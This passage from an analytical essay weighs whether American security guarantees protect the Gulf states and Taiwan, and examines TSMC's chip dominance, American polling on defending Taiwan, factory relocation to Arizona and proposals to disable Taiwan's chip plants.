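Many writers on Gulf security think the war has shown that American guarantees are unreliable. In March, RUSI's *The Gulf's Zeitenwende Moment* (the German word means a historic turning point) called America's conduct a "betrayal" of its security guarantees. Quilliam and Alexander (2026) argued in *Iran and Gaza conflicts teach Gulf states a hard-power lesson* that the Gulf monarchies should no longer rely on American guarantees.

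The complaint is partly about consultation. *Is a Post-American Gulf Possible?* (Coppieters, 2026), a paper from Qatar University, describes the attack on Iran as the latest in a long series of major decisions that Washington took without fully consulting the Gulf states, leaving them exposed to the consequences. The Qatar order does not prevent this, because it requires American officials to plan with Qatar how to respond to attacks on it, but not to consult Qatar before the United States starts a war with a neighbouring country.

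Hosting American forces helped make the Gulf states targets in a war they had not chosen, which is a worse problem than having an unreliable protector. More promises of the same type would not remove the risk of attack, and more American bases might increase it.

*A new security strategy for the Gulf Arab states* (2026), published in December by the London think tank Chatham House, described the present security model as "excessively reliant on the US". It proposes that the Gulf states integrate their defences, that they and Iran agree not to attack each other, and that the United States take a more advisory role. Engagement with Iran would be conditional. Hellyer (2026), in *How the Iran War Forced the Gulf to Rethink Its Security*, likewise thinks the monarchies have little choice but to build a credible system of collective security.

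A non-aggression pact with Iran would address the cause of the attacks more directly than another American promise. Iran has declared that it may strike any country from which its enemies operate, so it would probably ask for limits on what American forces could do from Gulf bases. A Gulf ruler would then have to trust Iran to keep its word and Washington to respect the limits, neither of which would be easy after this year.

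Integrated defence requires a degree of trust that the six Gulf monarchies have seldom had. They signed a joint defence agreement in 2000 under which an attack on one is an attack on all, but in 2017 Saudi Arabia, the UAE and Bahrain cut off trade and travel with Qatar for more than three years. Sharing radar data would help all six, since a drone that crosses one country's airspace may be on its way to another.

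### The case that the Gulf has no substitute

Salem (2026), in *The US will remain central to Gulf and Arab security*, accepts much of this criticism but expects the Gulf to keep its American ties on different terms, while finding more partners, building up its own resilience and putting more effort into diplomacy. Al-Mohanadi (2026), in *Gulf states can contain the threat from Iran and Israel*, also thinks the Gulf states can build a new security system but will need outside help.

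Outside help in defending the UAE, Saudi Arabia and Qatar would have to include interceptors, satellites that detect missile launches, and a navy able to keep the Strait of Hormuz open. Only the United States can supply all of these on the scale needed. Pakistan has a large army and nuclear weapons, which may reassure the Saudis, but it can't replace American air defences. Ukraine can help with cheap ways to shoot down drones. China buys a lot of Gulf oil but has shown little wish to fight for it.

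Some Gulf governments want more from Washington for this reason. CSIS's *How Arab Gulf States View the Emerging Iran Deal* predicts that they will try to upgrade the legal status of their partnerships, and even seek a treaty, while investing in anti-drone defences. Unlike Qatar's order, a treaty would have the Senate's approval and the force of international law, though a president could still withdraw from it. Approval would require a two-thirds vote, and a country seeking it would face questions about its human rights record and, in Qatar's case, its past funding of Gaza under Hamas.

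The governments' own conclusions are harder to establish than what analysts think they should conclude. Anwar Gargash, an adviser to the UAE's president, wrote that "it is inconceivable that this aggression should turn into a permanent state of threat", according to the Stimson Center, a Washington think tank. He wanted any settlement to curb Iran's missiles and drones as well as its nuclear programme. Qataris sounded more resigned. Nearly everyone the CSIS researchers spoke to in Qatar said that "Iran is here to stay".

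The Gulf governments have consistently hedged by seeking other security partners while keeping the United States as the most important one. In October 2025, Qatar's Ministry of Foreign Affairs called Trump's order an important step in the two countries' defence partnership. In December 2025 the Quincy Institute, which favours a smaller American military role abroad, interviewed officials in Riyadh and Doha and found their governments looking for additional security partners while staying closely aligned with the United States. A year later, after Iranian missiles had done enormous damage, the UAE and Qatar both signed the San Francisco Declaration. AGSI's *The Gulf's Shift to Layered Security* (2026) describes the resulting approach as a combination of stronger armed forces, diplomacy, several outside partners and preparation at home.

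Milani (2026), in *How will the Iran war reshape the Persian Gulf?*, expects American predominance in the region to erode after the war and China to see an opportunity. Compute makes that opportunity harder for China to take. The UAE gave up Huawei equipment to get American chips and would risk its next chip shipment if it turned to China for radars or missiles, whereas an oil state that changed protectors could still sell its oil.

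## Taiwan: does making the chips bring protection?

Most of the Gulf's computing power was only planned when Washington gave Qatar its guarantee, so the Gulf is a weak test of whether compute brings protection. Taiwan is a better test because its biggest company, TSMC, already makes almost every leading AI chip. Taiwan has no defence treaty with the United States, which does not formally recognise it as a country. This counts against the idea that a patron protects whoever holds a scarce resource, since Taiwan should then have the firmest American promise of all. China claims the island and has never ruled out taking it by force.

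### How much of the world's chipmaking is in Taiwan

TSMC took a record 72.5 per cent of the world's contract chipmaking revenue in the second quarter of 2026, according to figures from TrendForce, a Taipei research firm, reported by Focus Taiwan. Some of that revenue comes from plants abroad. Van Gerven's *Taiwan continues to dominate the leading edge* gives an older TrendForce estimate that factories in Taiwan had 68 per cent of world capacity for advanced chips (the 16-nanometre generation or newer) and 80 per cent for processes that need extreme ultraviolet light, which include the newest. TrendForce expected Taiwan's share of advanced capacity to fall to 60 per cent by 2027.

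People often quote a higher figure, such as the Taipei Times's (2023) estimate that Taiwan's share of "high-end chips" is above 90 per cent, but this depends on a narrower definition. TSMC's technical lead is also smaller than its sales suggest, since Intel and Samsung both brought 2-nanometre chips to market before it did, according to TechInsights' *McClean Report May 2026* (2026). Packaging may be the tighter bottleneck for AI chips. Akimitsu finds that a single firm does nearly 90 per cent of the advanced packaging they need.

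### Addison's silicon shield

The journalist Craig Addison gave the argument its name in *A 'Silicon Shield' Protects Taiwan From China* (September 2000). He pointed out that Taiwan had become the third-largest maker of computer hardware, and that companies such as IBM, Dell and Cisco relied on its factories. A Chinese attack, he argued, would wipe trillions of dollars off the value of American, Japanese and European technology companies. He thought this dependence made it "highly probable" that the United States would fight for Taiwan, and that Chinese leaders would therefore "think long and hard" before attacking.

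Addison's precedent was the 1991 Gulf War, which he thought had more to do with oil than with Kuwait's freedom. It is a weaker precedent than he assumed, because Kuwait's oil did not stop Iraq from invading, though it may have helped to bring the American army that arrived after Kuwait had fallen. Iraq also had no nuclear weapons, whereas defending Taiwan would mean fighting China, which does.

A newer version of the argument, as Asia Times describes it, is that China will not attack because doing so would cut off chips its own economy depends on, about a third of which come from Taiwan. Either version could fail without the other. China might need the chips and still doubt that America would fight, or it might expect a war with America and think the island worth it.

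Supporters still make Addison's case. The Stimson Center's *All-In on AI* (2026) argues that closer cooperation on AI could reinforce the shield by deepening the American interest in Taiwan's security. Taiwan's foreign minister, Lin Chia-lung, wrote in Foreign Affairs in November 2026 that the island was "indispensable" to American ambitions in AI.

### A commitment older than the chips

In January 1950 President Truman announced that the United States would not defend Taiwan, where the losing side in China's civil war had taken refuge. He changed his mind in June, when North Korea invaded the South, and sent the Seventh Fleet into the Taiwan Strait. The United States and Taiwan signed a mutual defence treaty in 1954, when Taiwan exported mostly sugar and rice.

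President Carter ended the treaty after recognising the government in Beijing in 1979. Congress thought he had left Taiwan too exposed and passed the Taiwan Relations Act that spring. The law provides for selling Taiwan defensive weapons and requires the United States to keep the ability to resist an attack on the island. It describes any attempt to settle Taiwan's future by force as "a threat to the peace and security of the Western Pacific area". Trump's order on Qatar uses almost the same phrase, except that the threat is to the United States. The 1979 law leaves the response to the president and Congress and does not oblige them to fight. However, a president cannot cancel the law alone, whereas he could cancel the Qatar order.

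The United States gave Taiwan its firmest promise long before Morris Chang founded TSMC in 1987, and replaced it with a weaker one in 1979. Since then Taiwan has become the main source of the world's most advanced chips, yet no president has asked the Senate for a new treaty. A columnist in the Taipei Times (2025) calls the silicon shield a myth for much this reason, arguing that Washington has wanted to keep the island out of Communist hands since 1945. That date is a little early, since Truman hesitated in 1950, but the interest clearly came before the chips.

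In 1996, China fired missiles into the Taiwan Strait to frighten Taiwanese voters, and the United States sent two aircraft carrier groups. Addison took this as a sign that Washington would not allow any disruption to Taiwan's exports. But American warships had also come to Taiwan's aid in 1958, when China was bombarding its outlying islands and there were no such exports to protect.

Even without a treaty, chips might have strengthened the US commitment to Taiwan. President Biden said four times in 2021 and 2022, during a global chip shortage, that the United States would defend Taiwan, going further than his predecessors had. Each time, his officials said that policy had not changed. The official position is still "strategic ambiguity", which means the United States does not say whether it would fight.

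Trump has treated the chips partly as a grievance, complaining in 2024 that Taiwan had taken America's chip business and saying it should pay for its defence. *Americans Dislike China, Waver on Whether To Help Taiwan* (Boyer, 2026) reports that in 2026 he called a $14 billion arms package for Taiwan "a very good negotiating chip". His State Department had already held up a separate $11.5 billion sale ahead of a meeting with China's leader, Xi Jinping, according to *Chinese Public Ambivalent on Use of Force Against Taiwan* (China Focus, 2026).

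Taiwan has not received even the softer promises that Gulf states have. China Money Network's *Taiwan Casts Itself as Essential U.S. Tech Partner in China AI Race* (2026) notes that the State Department lists it as a "Non-Signatory Participant" in Pax Silica. Taiwan also did not sign the San Francisco Declaration, though Qatar did. The obvious explanation is that many signatories avoid treating Taiwan as a state for fear of angering China. But if concentration of chips could overcome this obstacle, we would expect it to have done so for Taiwan.

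The chips may still have kept the United States from giving up more of its commitments to Taiwan after it ended their treaty to improve relations with China.

### Would Americans fight for the chips?

The Chicago Council on Global Affairs, a research organisation, first asked Americans in 1982 whether they would favour sending troops if China invaded Taiwan, and only 19 per cent said they would, according to Voice of America's *Survey*. The table lists later answers alongside TrendForce's estimates of TSMC's share of contract chipmaking in the second quarter of each year.

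| Year | Favour sending troops | TSMC's market share |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 40% | about 52% |
| 2021 | 52% | about 53% |
| 2024 | 36% | about 62% |
| 2025 | 43% | about 70% |

Public support jumped in a year when TSMC's share hardly moved, then fell by 16 points while the share grew by nine. If dependence on Taiwanese chips drove public opinion, support should have risen with TSMC's share. The Chicago Council on Global Affairs' *Americans Grow More Supportive of Aiding Taiwan in a China Crisis* (2025) found support recovering in 2025, but 51 per cent still opposed sending troops.

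American support for Taiwan has fallen again in more recent polls. In May 2026, YouGov found that 34 per cent of Americans wanted a strong stand to stop China from taking Taiwan by force, down from 51 per cent three years earlier, while 36 per cent thought good relations with China mattered more. Smeltz, Kafura and colleagues (2026), in *Americans, Foreign Policy, and the 2026 Midterms*, found that 57 per cent favoured cooperating with Beijing, up from 40 per cent in 2024. Support for Taiwan fell even as the AI boom made its factories more important.

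The peak in 2021 may have occurred because carmakers and console buyers were then noticing the chip shortage. *Chips and democracy* (Lin, Fu and Chang-Liao, 2025) tested this with two survey experiments, one during a severe shortage and one after supply had settled. The experiments compared how much a country's democracy and its ability to make advanced chips affected Americans' willingness to intervene for it. Chipmaking raised support significantly during the shortage, but the effect diminished once supply was normal. Democracy had a more consistent effect. This suggests that protection that depends on the American public is strongest when chips are already scarce, as they would be after an invasion. It may be weaker when supply is normal, which is when Beijing would be deciding whether to attack.

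How much Americans like Taiwan also seems to matter. The Global Taiwan Institute's *Polls Indicate that the US Public Supports Taiwan Defense* (2025) reports a survey of 522 Americans, 64 per cent of whom supported defending the island. Support was twice as high among those with the best opinion of Taiwan as among those with the worst, while opinions of China made no significant difference. The 64 per cent figure is probably so much higher than the Chicago Council's because the question did not mention troops or casualties.

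More respondents cite chips when a poll suggests reasons to them. In a 2025 survey by the Reagan Institute, 71 per cent accepted Taiwan's role as a chipmaker as a reason for military action, according to Taiwan News. But 70 per cent accepted the security of allies such as Japan, and the same share accepted American credibility. The institute's *U.S. National Survey of Foreign Policy Attitudes* (2026) found that 66 per cent thought Taiwan's security mattered to the United States. The figure was 65 per cent for Israel and 69 per cent for the war in Ukraine, though nobody depends on Israel or Ukraine for AI chips.

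### What Beijing stands to lose

Evidence about whether chipmaking deters an invasion should come from China, but very little does. A Taipei Times review (2022) criticized Addison's documentary on the shield for having no insight from Beijing. China has not invaded Taiwan, but it did not invade in the decades before TSMC existed either. Its military exercises around the island have grown larger since 2022, and China Focus describes a debate in Chinese foreign affairs journals early in 2026 over whether this was the "best window" for unification by force.

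American policy may also have weakened the protection Taiwan gets from its chips. Since 2020 Washington has stopped TSMC from making advanced chips for Huawei, and it has since restricted what other Chinese companies can buy. China still gets many ordinary chips from Taiwan, but the fewer advanced ones it gets, the less it would lose by invading. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) concludes that an invasion would harm Western AI far more than Chinese AI, because the West relies on Taiwan for its chips. If that is right, the factories give the United States more reason to worry about war than they give China to avoid it.

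Pham and Scholten (2026) argue in *The Chain of Peace* that TSMC's dependence on foreign suppliers deters China from invading Taiwan. The factories need Dutch lithography machines, Japanese chemicals and American design software, so conquering the island for them would be pointless. If TSMC could make chips from Taiwanese inputs alone, they argue, China would have a reason to invade, because it could seize the factories and run them. They contrast this with Japan's seizure of Indonesian oil fields in the Second World War, when taking the territory meant taking the resource. Their reasoning holds if China wants chips, but it applies much less if China wants Taiwan for national unity or naval strategy, and Beijing's claim to the island is older than the chip industry.

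The same dependence could also draw the United States into a war, as Goldstein (2026) warns in *Don't let Taiwan's silicon shield become a US silicon trap*. The quarrel over Taiwan began in 1949, so chips would not be the cause of such a war, but they could make it harder for an American president to stay out.

### Moving the factories to Arizona

The United States can pay TSMC to build factories in Arizona, but an oil importer that feared for Kuwait could not move Kuwait's oil fields. Akimitsu similarly argues that production of critical minerals such as gallium is concentrated because of where the refineries are, not because deposits are rare, so industrial policy can shift it.

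Congress began with subsidies, providing $52.7 billion for the semiconductor industry and another $24 billion in tax credits through the CHIPS and Science Act of 2022, according to the Center for Growth and Opportunity (2023). The total of $76.7 billion is about what the United States spent on defending the Gulf in eighteen months, based on O'Hanlon's estimate. TSMC's grant was $6.6 billion, but the tax credit is worth more to it, especially since Congress raised the rate to 35 per cent in 2025 for companies starting construction by the end of 2026.

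Trump added the threat of tariffs. The two governments agreed in January 2026 that Taiwanese companies would invest $250 billion in the United States and that American tariffs on most Taiwanese goods would not exceed 15 per cent. While a Taiwanese company builds a chip plant in America, it can import two and a half times the plant's planned capacity without paying the special tariff on chips. Once the plant is finished, it can import one and a half times the capacity. A company building a plant for 20,000 wafers a month (the silicon discs from which chips are cut) could bring in 50,000 a month during construction and 30,000 afterwards.

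In July 2026 TSMC added $100 billion to an earlier commitment of $165 billion, for a total of 12 factories and a research centre in Arizona. Chen (2026), in *TSMC weighs margin hit against long-term AI payoff in US push*, reports that investors were more worried about TSMC's profit margins. In early December Trump attended a ground-breaking in Arizona, and Deutscher (2026), in *TSMC to invest $100B more in US chip infrastructure*, reported a further $100 billion. If that is in addition to the July figure, the total is $365 billion.

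Trump expects America's share of chipmaking to reach 50 per cent. Taiwan's economy minister, Kung Ming-hsin, replied that TSMC was building or planning 16 plants at home, including packaging plants, and that the United States could never match that number, according to TechNews' *經長：台積電在台灣將建 16 座廠，美國怎麼蓋都達不到* (2026). In April 2025, when TSMC planned six factories in Arizona, it estimated that they would have about 30 per cent of its capacity for 2-nanometre and newer chips. Doubling the number of Arizona factories should raise that share, but probably not to half, because TSMC is also expanding in Taiwan.

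SETN's *紐時：輝達、蘋果仍仰賴台製晶片 台積電亞利桑那廠難改變現況* (2026), citing the New York Times, reports that Nvidia and Apple still rely on chips from Taiwan. David Feith, a former White House official, told a forum in Taipei that the island's role in AI was irreplaceable for the foreseeable future (Fan, 2026, *Taiwan's global AI role pivotal, US analyst says*). But he worried that Taiwan was spending too little on its own defence, and he thought that factory permits could slow Taiwanese companies in America.

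Taiwan's government tries to keep the best technology at home through what officials call the N-2 rule, which limits TSMC's overseas plants to processes at least two generations behind its newest in Taiwan. The rule only partly protects Taiwan's role in AI, because Nvidia's recent AI chips use processes one or two generations behind the newest, which usually goes into phones first. TSMC made the first American wafer of Nvidia's Blackwell chips in Arizona in October 2025, but it still had to go to Taiwan for packaging. The need for packaging then tied AI chip production to Taiwan more firmly than the rule did.

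Many Taiwanese see relocation as a threat to their security. In 2023 the Taipei Times reported worries that American subsidies would undermine the shield. Yet Lin and colleagues found that Americans were more willing to defend a country that had built advanced chip plants in the United States, perhaps because they saw it as a fair partner. Relocation might therefore make the American public friendlier to Taiwan while making the American government less dependent on it. The reduced dependence is likely to matter more in a crisis, when a president would weigh the loss of Taiwan's factories against a war with China, but it will take years to develop.

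### Proposals to disable the factories

*Broken Nest*, a 2021 article by Jared McKinney and Peter Harris in the US Army War College's journal, proposed that Taiwan threaten to destroy TSMC's factories if China invaded, a plan similar to the old ones for the Saudi oil fields. McKinney and Harris made the proposal because they doubted that the United States could still be sure of defeating an invasion. If Taiwan carried out the threat, China would gain a ruined industry and cause itself an economic crisis. They suggested an automatic trigger to make the threat believable, and refuge abroad for Taiwan's chip engineers. In 2023 Robert O'Brien, Trump's former national security adviser, said that the United States and its allies would never let the factories fall into Chinese hands.

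Taiwan's officials objected. Its defence minister at the time, Chiu Kuo-cheng, said the armed forces would not tolerate anyone blowing up Taiwanese facilities. The head of the National Security Bureau, Chen Ming-tong, had called such plans unnecessary, because TSMC could not operate without foreign supplies even if China captured it. Pham and Scholten's account of the supply chain supports him. Explosives may also not be needed to disable the lithography machines. In 2024 Bloomberg reported that ASML, the Dutch company that makes the most advanced ones, could shut them down remotely.

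The threat would probably do little to deter China. If Chinese leaders want the island for its own sake, they may accept the loss of factories whose best chips they cannot buy. The damage would fall heavily on American companies, and most of all on the Taiwanese, who would lose their livelihood whether or not the invasion succeeded. Beijing could also cite the plan as proof that Americans care about the factories and not the people, which could weaken Taiwan's will to fight. Taiwanese confidence in American protection is already fragile. Stanford APARC's *Survey Reveals How Taiwanese Citizens View National Security* found that belief that the United States would defend Taiwan fell by about ten points after Trump's election.

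In one respect the United States would find it easier to give up Taiwan's factories than the Saudi oil fields, because it can first build replacements at home.

### Taiwan is not an oil state

Taiwan's economy depends heavily on chips. They made up about 35 per cent of its goods exports in 2024, and AI servers have since pushed its exports much higher. The government depends far less on the industry for revenue. TSMC's income tax for 2024 was about NT$233 billion, some of it owed abroad, while Taiwan's total tax revenue was about NT$3.8 trillion. The company therefore supplied at most about 6 per cent, a far smaller share than oil provided in the Arab states that Beblawi described. Its employees and suppliers also pay tax, but any industrial country raises revenue that way.

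Taiwan differs from an oil state in what its chip workers do and who gets the money, not in how many of them there are. The semiconductor industry employs a little over 300,000 people, roughly 3 per cent of the workforce, and the oil industry employed a similar share in Beblawi's figures. But TSMC's income depends on thousands of engineers improving its processes every year, and a government that drove them away would soon lose the tax revenue. Private investors own most of the company, and the state holds about 6 per cent. For 2024, TSMC paid its staff bonuses and profit shares averaging roughly NT$2 million (about $60,000) per employee. The rest of Taiwan's workforce has jobs in other industries and pays taxes on its wages.

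Taiwan also became a democracy as its chip industry grew, the opposite of what the resource curse would predict. The government lifted martial law in 1987, the year Chang founded TSMC, and held its first direct presidential election in 1996. Becoming the world's leading chipmaker probably did not cause democratization, but it did not prevent it.

Chipmaking strains Taiwan's power supply. TSMC used a little under a tenth of the island's electricity in 2023, and the credit rating company S&P Global projected that its share could reach almost a quarter by 2030. Taiwan imports nearly all its fuel. Gas-fired plants generate close to half of its power, and its gas stocks would last less than two weeks. About a third of the gas came from Qatar before Iran's attacks stopped production there. A Chinese blockade could therefore halt the factories without any missiles hitting them. In 2025, Americans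 were split 47 to 47 per cent on whether the US Navy should break such a blockade.
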